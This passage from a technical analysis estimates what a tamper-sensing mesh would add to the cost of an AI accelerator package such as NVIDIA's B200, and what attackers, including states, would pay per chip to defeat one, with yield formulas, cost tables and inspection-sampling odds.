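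An attacker who studied spare units would learn the layout, the thickness of each layer and the position of the monitor, but not the individual fingerprint of the next mesh. Randomizing the layout, as in IBM's wrapped coprocessors, would make the spares less useful. Immler and colleagues similarly suggested that the circuit combine different parts of the cover for each measurement, but they had not built it. A package factory could perhaps produce several versions of the mesh, though it would have to test each one.

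How much practice helps depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose each attempt succeeds 5% of the time and every failure destroys the accelerator. An attacker who needs a signing key from any one accelerator would have a 90% chance of getting it within 45 attempts. An owner who wanted unrestricted use of 1,000 accelerators would have to destroy about 19,000 others. The same mesh could therefore fail to protect a key that is valuable on its own and still prevent unrestricted use on a large scale, as long as practice did not raise the success rate too far. Giving every accelerator its own key, and letting a remote party revoke a leaked key, would limit the damage from a single success.

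An outer enclosure would restrict how an attacker could bring tools to the package, which would make practice less useful. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2022) monitored radio waves inside a server's metal case. Under ideal conditions, they detected needles 0.1 mm thick once the needles were 16 mm inside. That depth is more than three times the thickness of AMD's MI300X package, so the method suits a server case better than a package.

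In *Can't Touch This*, Götte and Scheuermann (2022) rotate the mesh. The motion makes tampering harder, so the mesh can be less sensitive than a stationary one. A package has no room for moving parts, but a larger enclosure around several accelerators might. An attacker would then have to get past two sensors that work on different principles, and practice on both.

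## What would a mesh add to the cost of a package, and to the cost of an attack?

No manufacturer has published a price for a tamper-sensing mesh in an accelerator package, so an estimate has to start from the cost of an ordinary package and add the cost of the mesh's parts. The most detailed public breakdown of an ordinary package's cost is Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, which covers the accelerator module but not the server around it.

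| Part of an NVIDIA B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| HBM | $2,900 |
| Packaging | $1,100 |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 |
| Compute dies | $900 |
| Remaining parts, assembly and testing | about $500 |

NVIDIA reportedly sells the B200 for $30,000 to $40,000. The cost of failed packages, $420 to $1,700, is the least certain figure in the table because Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from 65% to 95% of packages pass their tests. It is also the figure a mesh is most likely to increase.

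### Layers, lid and monitor

Epoch AI groups the substrate's cost with that of power delivery and other auxiliary parts. Its *Methodology* for the same dataset puts the total at between $250 for Google's TPU v5e and $800 for AMD's MI355X, so the substrate alone probably costs a few hundred dollars at most. Two meshes would require going from 10 to 12 build-up layers on each side. If the price rose in proportion to the number of layers, that would add about $60 to an illustrative $300 substrate.

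Substrates are also in short supply. Counterpoint Research's *From T Glass Crisis Capacity Erosion The Multi Year Substrate Shortage* forecast that prices would rise by 3 to 5% per quarter in the first half of 2026, with a supply gap of about 20% because new factories would not open until 2027. Wccftech's *MSG Maker, Ajinomoto, To Raise Prices By 30%* reports a further increase of 5 to 10% in the second half of the year, and more than 30% for buyers without a contract. It also repeats a rumor that Ajinomoto, which supplies the insulating film between the layers, may raise its own price by at least 30%. A substrate with 24 build-up layers needs a fifth more film than one with 20. While film is scarce, a manufacturer might lose more money from accelerators it couldn't build than from the extra $60 per substrate.

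A monitor circuit the size of Thales' sensor would take up about 6 cents' worth of silicon, given that the B200's two compute dies cost about $900 for 1,600 mm², or 56 cents per square millimeter. Designing and certifying the whole system would cost far more, but the manufacturer could spread this over many units. Epoch AI assumes total Blackwell shipments of 4.5 to 5 million. Spread over 5 million accelerators, a $100 million development effort, the top of Petrie and Aarne's range, would cost $20 each. A special version built only for an international agreement might sell 100,000 units, which would raise the development cost to $1,000 each.

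There are no published prices for a sensing lid or ring. A thin mesh film on an ordinary copper lid, with a narrow laminate ring inside the stiffener, might add $50, but this is only a guess. A ceramic plate would probably cost more.

Testing should be fairly cheap. Immler and colleagues' monitor takes 31 milliseconds per scan, so averaging 200 scans at that speed would take about 6 seconds. Letting the package settle at a second temperature might take another minute or two. If a tester costs $200 an hour, 90 seconds would cost $5.

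### Faults in a bare substrate

A single break anywhere in a loop makes the loop useless, and so does a short between two stretches of it. If such faults occur at random, with an average of D per square centimeter, a mesh of area A has DA faults on average. The chance that it has none is

Y = exp(−DA).

Assuming, for illustration, 0.001 faults per square centimeter, a mesh covering one 49 cm² face of a 70 mm square package has a yield of exp(−0.049), or 95%. Newer packages are larger. Money Today (2026), a South Korean news outlet, gives substrate sizes of 81.5 by 74.8 mm for NVIDIA's Blackwell and 153 by 77.5 mm for Rubin Ultra.

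Trace width matters even more than area. A common rule in chip manufacturing is that the number of damaging faults scales with the inverse square of the line width, because small particles far outnumber large ones. If the rate of 0.001 applies to 20 µm lines, it would be 0.004 for 10 µm lines.

| Substrate | One mesh, 20 µm lines | Two meshes, 20 µm lines | One mesh, 10 µm lines |
|---|---|---|---|
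| 70 mm square, 49 cm² | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| Blackwell, 61 cm² | 94% | 89% | 78% |
| Rubin Ultra, 119 cm² | 89% | 79% | 62% |

Real faults tend to cluster, so the true yield may be somewhat better than the formula predicts for the same average fault rate. But the factory can't easily repair the faults it finds. A speaker from the circuit-board maker Wus explains in PCB007 Magazine that a layer can no longer be inspected once it is laminated into the board, so the risk of a hidden fault grows with each layer.

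The financial loss is still modest, because the factory can test the mesh by measuring resistance between its ends before anyone mounts a die. With two meshes on a Blackwell-sized substrate, the factory would scrap 11% of its substrates. Spreading that loss over the good ones would add about $47 to the $360 that each substrate costs with the extra layers.

### Faults after sealing

A mesh failure costs much more after the factory has sealed the package, because the dies and memory are already inside. If the contents are worth $6,000, roughly the cost of a B200 without its auxiliary parts, and 1% of packages fail at this stage, the loss adds 6,000 × 0.01/0.99, or about $60, to the cost of each good package. At 5% it would add about $316. If the factory detected the faulty 11% of Blackwell substrates only after sealing, the cost would be nearly $800 per package instead of $47.

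Manufacturers already sequence their work to avoid such losses. Epoch AI notes that they mount the auxiliary components only after the package passes its final test. They could do the same with every part of the mesh except the seam.

Components embedded in the substrate, such as capacitors, carry a similar risk. Counterpoint Research points out that one defective part means scrapping the entire package.

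Late failures are also becoming more expensive as memory prices rise. Epoch AI estimates that memory grew from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The older H200 cost about $3,480 to make, while Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* puts the HBM alone for one Rubin GPU at about $4,943. The article's total for a two-GPU board adds up only if it counts that amount once, but the price per gigabyte, about $17, suggests that the figure is for one GPU. TrendForce relays a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that HBM will reach $53 per gigabyte by 2027. Rubin's 288 GB would then cost about $15,000, and losing 1% of packages would add roughly $150 per package in memory alone.

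The manufacturer could recover some of these losses. If it armed the tamper response last, it could try to remove a badly sealed lid and attach another, at some risk to the dies. It could also sell packages with a faulty seal as ordinary accelerators, unless a law or agreement required a mesh in every unit.

### The total

The parts add up to about $240 for a B200-sized package. Most of the inputs are illustrative, so the estimate is useful mainly for showing which parts add the most cost.

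| Added cost per good package | Illustrative amount |
|---|---|
| Four extra substrate layers | $60 |
| Substrates scrapped because of mesh faults | $47 |
| Sensing film and ring in the lid | $50 |
| Monitor circuits | $1 |
| Design and certification, 5 million units | $20 |
| Testing | $5 |
| Packages lost after sealing, 1% | $60 |
| Total | $243 |

That is about 4% of the cost of making a B200 and 0.7% of a $35,000 selling price. The second figure is below the 1 to 2% that Petrie and Aarne consider a significant burden. With the other costs unchanged, the total would reach 2% of the selling price if about 8% of packages failed after sealing.

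But the buyer may pay more than the manufacturer's extra cost. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA keeps about 80% of the B200's price after paying for its manufacture. If NVIDIA kept the same margin on the mesh, each dollar of cost would add $5 to the price, so the mesh would add about $1,200, or 3.5%. That is above Petrie and Aarne's ordinary limit, but below the 5% they suggest if a regulation requires the enclosure and far below the 20% they suggest if leaders strongly support it.

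### Costs after the sale

Performance lost to added heat could easily cost more than the mesh itself. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that large cloud companies will pay $55,000 for each Rubin GPU. If a sensing layer in the lid made the dies 4 degrees hotter and reduced output by 6%, as Frore's projection implies, the buyer would lose the equivalent of $3,300 per GPU, more than ten times the cost of all the parts in the table.

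False alarms also cost more after the sale, because the owner loses an accelerator at its selling price. If an accelerator has one destructive false alarm per thousand years of operation, it has a 0.5% chance of being destroyed by one in five years. At a price of $55,000, the expected loss is $275 per accelerator, slightly more than the cost of adding the mesh. If 1% of seams cracked over the same period, the expected loss would rise by another $550.

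### Claims of low added cost

Two developers of tamper-sensing packages have described their designs as inexpensive, but neither gave a price or was designing for an accelerator. Clarke reports in *Chip security shield blocks backside hacks* that CEA-Leti, which developed a shield for the back of the die in security chips, says it uses standard packaging processes and needs only a few more steps, at "low additional cost".

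The claim may be true of the factory work on an accelerator. Epoch AI prices a finished wafer of B200 dies at about $17,000, so a few steps of metal and polymer would probably add only a small percentage to that price. Even if the extra work ruined one wafer in a hundred, the loss would be only a few dollars per good die. But the claim leaves out cooling, which the polymer layers would make much harder.

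IBM's *Multi Chip Hardware Security Module* predicts that its design will "reduce overall cost" compared with an HSM on a plug-in card, where each chip has its own package. Putting all the chips in one package eliminates the separate packages and most of the circuit board. An accelerator's dies already share a package, so the design would add its own costs without those savings.

### What an attacker pays per chip

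An attacker has to pay once to develop a method and then again for each accelerator. If the development cost is F, the attacker opens n chips, the labor and machine time for each chip cost m, and a fraction q of the chips, each worth V, are destroyed in the attempt, the average cost per chip is

C = F/n + m + qV.

As an illustration, suppose development costs $20 million, the attacker opens 10,000 chips, labor costs $2,000 per chip, and the attack destroys 5% of chips worth $40,000 each. Development, labor and destroyed chips then each add $2,000 per chip, for a total of $6,000. At Morgan Stanley's price for Rubin, the total would be $6,750.

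| Chips opened | Development per chip | Labor per chip | Chips destroyed, per chip | Total per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $204,000 |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $24,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| 100,000 | $200 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,200 |

An attacker with only a hundred chips would do better to look for unprotected ones. For an attacker with 100,000 chips, the cost of developing the attack is small per chip, so the mesh can raise the cost only by making each attempt slower or more likely to fail.

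The formula gives the cost per chip opened. The cost per chip that still works is that figure divided by 1 − q. If 5% of the chips fail, the cost rises from $6,000 to $6,300. The owner would then pay about 16% more than the normal price of a chip to get an unrestricted one, which might not deter anyone who badly wanted it. With the other inputs unchanged, a mesh that destroyed 45% of the chips would raise the cost per working chip to $40,000, as much as the chip itself, so the owner would pay twice the normal price.

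If export controls or an international agreement prevented the attacker from buying more accelerators, each one lost would be worth more to them than its $40,000 purchase price. But the attacker could practice on old or defective units, which would be cheap to destroy. Even at full price, $20 million would buy 500 accelerators, though it would leave nothing for staff or equipment.

### Attacks that have to work in bulk

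A contributor to the online discussion *Putting the “verifier” on the same chip as the GPU* argues that destroying a chip is a weak defense by itself, because an attacker can experiment on a few chips and improve. The contributor considers scale a stronger defense, because training a frontier model takes so many chips that an attack requiring careful handwork on each one is of little use. The altered chips would also have to run for weeks in a data center without further attention. The contributor expects changing the wiring inside 10,000 or more chips to be completely infeasible, but says this rests on general principle, not specific knowledge.

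Another participant estimates that altering a chip with a focused ion beam machine would probably cost less than $1,000. The estimate assumes about a day of preparation and less than an hour on a university's machine, rented for $100 to $350 an hour. At an hour per chip, 10,000 chips would need 10,000 machine hours, or five machines working ordinary hours for a year. But the preparation time comes from research on a small microcontroller, in which the researchers read data from memory without changing any wiring. Other participants doubted that the figure would apply to a modern, defended chip.

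Both estimates cover changing a die but not getting through a mesh first. Cutting a window 5 mm square in a mesh with 20 µm lines and spaces would sever 125 traces. If reconnecting each one took five minutes on a machine that rents for $350 an hour, the repairs alone would cost about $3,600 per chip. Opening 10,000 chips would take about 12 machines running day and night for a year. An attacker who could drill through an opening for a thermal via would avoid all of this work and its cost.

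Attackers also have more reason to automate when they target more chips. Suppose spending $100 million on development instead of $20 million reduced labor to $200 per chip and losses to 1%. For 10,000 chips, the automated attack would cost $10,600 per chip, more than the manual one. For 100,000, it would cost $1,600 per chip instead of $4,200. The two methods would cost the same at about 24,000 chips. Having to attack many chips is therefore an obstacle only while each package needs individual attention. Differences between packages, such as randomized trace layouts, would make automation harder.

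The requirement to keep running for weeks is probably harder to get around. If the repaired meshes caused an average of one false alarm per chip every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 would lose about 19 chips a week. The attacker could tolerate this for a short training run, but over a year it would destroy a tenth of the cluster. Disabling the tamper response permanently would prevent these losses but require more work on each chip.

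### What a state could afford

Petrie and Aarne conclude from the public literature that the best secure enclosures are very difficult to defeat but that states can likely compromise them, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. They have little evidence either way. Nobody has publicly broken the IBM and Private Machines products that hold the highest FIPS 140 rating, though an older IBM coprocessor has been broken. They also mention rumors of US government projects with stronger protection, and say that hardware security favors the attacker more than cryptography does.

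Their view is plausible, and in the illustrative example the cost would hardly deter a state, since opening 10,000 accelerators would cost $60 million and buying them would cost $400 million. The unknown cost per device matters more than whether a state can defeat one enclosure. If a specialist needed three months for each package, at $100,000 in wages and equipment, 10,000 packages would cost a billion dollars and take 2,500 years of skilled work. A state might still pay $100,000 per package to get a few signing keys, but probably not to open a whole cluster.

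A state that has signed an agreement would also have to hide any tampering. Petrie and Aarne think even imperfect seals would make it difficult to tamper with a large fraction of a data center unnoticed. Suppose inspectors can recognize an opened package, and the owner has opened one in ten. Checking 30 packages at random would give the inspectors a 96% chance of finding at least one of the opened ones. If the owner had opened only one accelerator out of 100,000 to steal its key, the same check would have a 0.03% chance of finding it.
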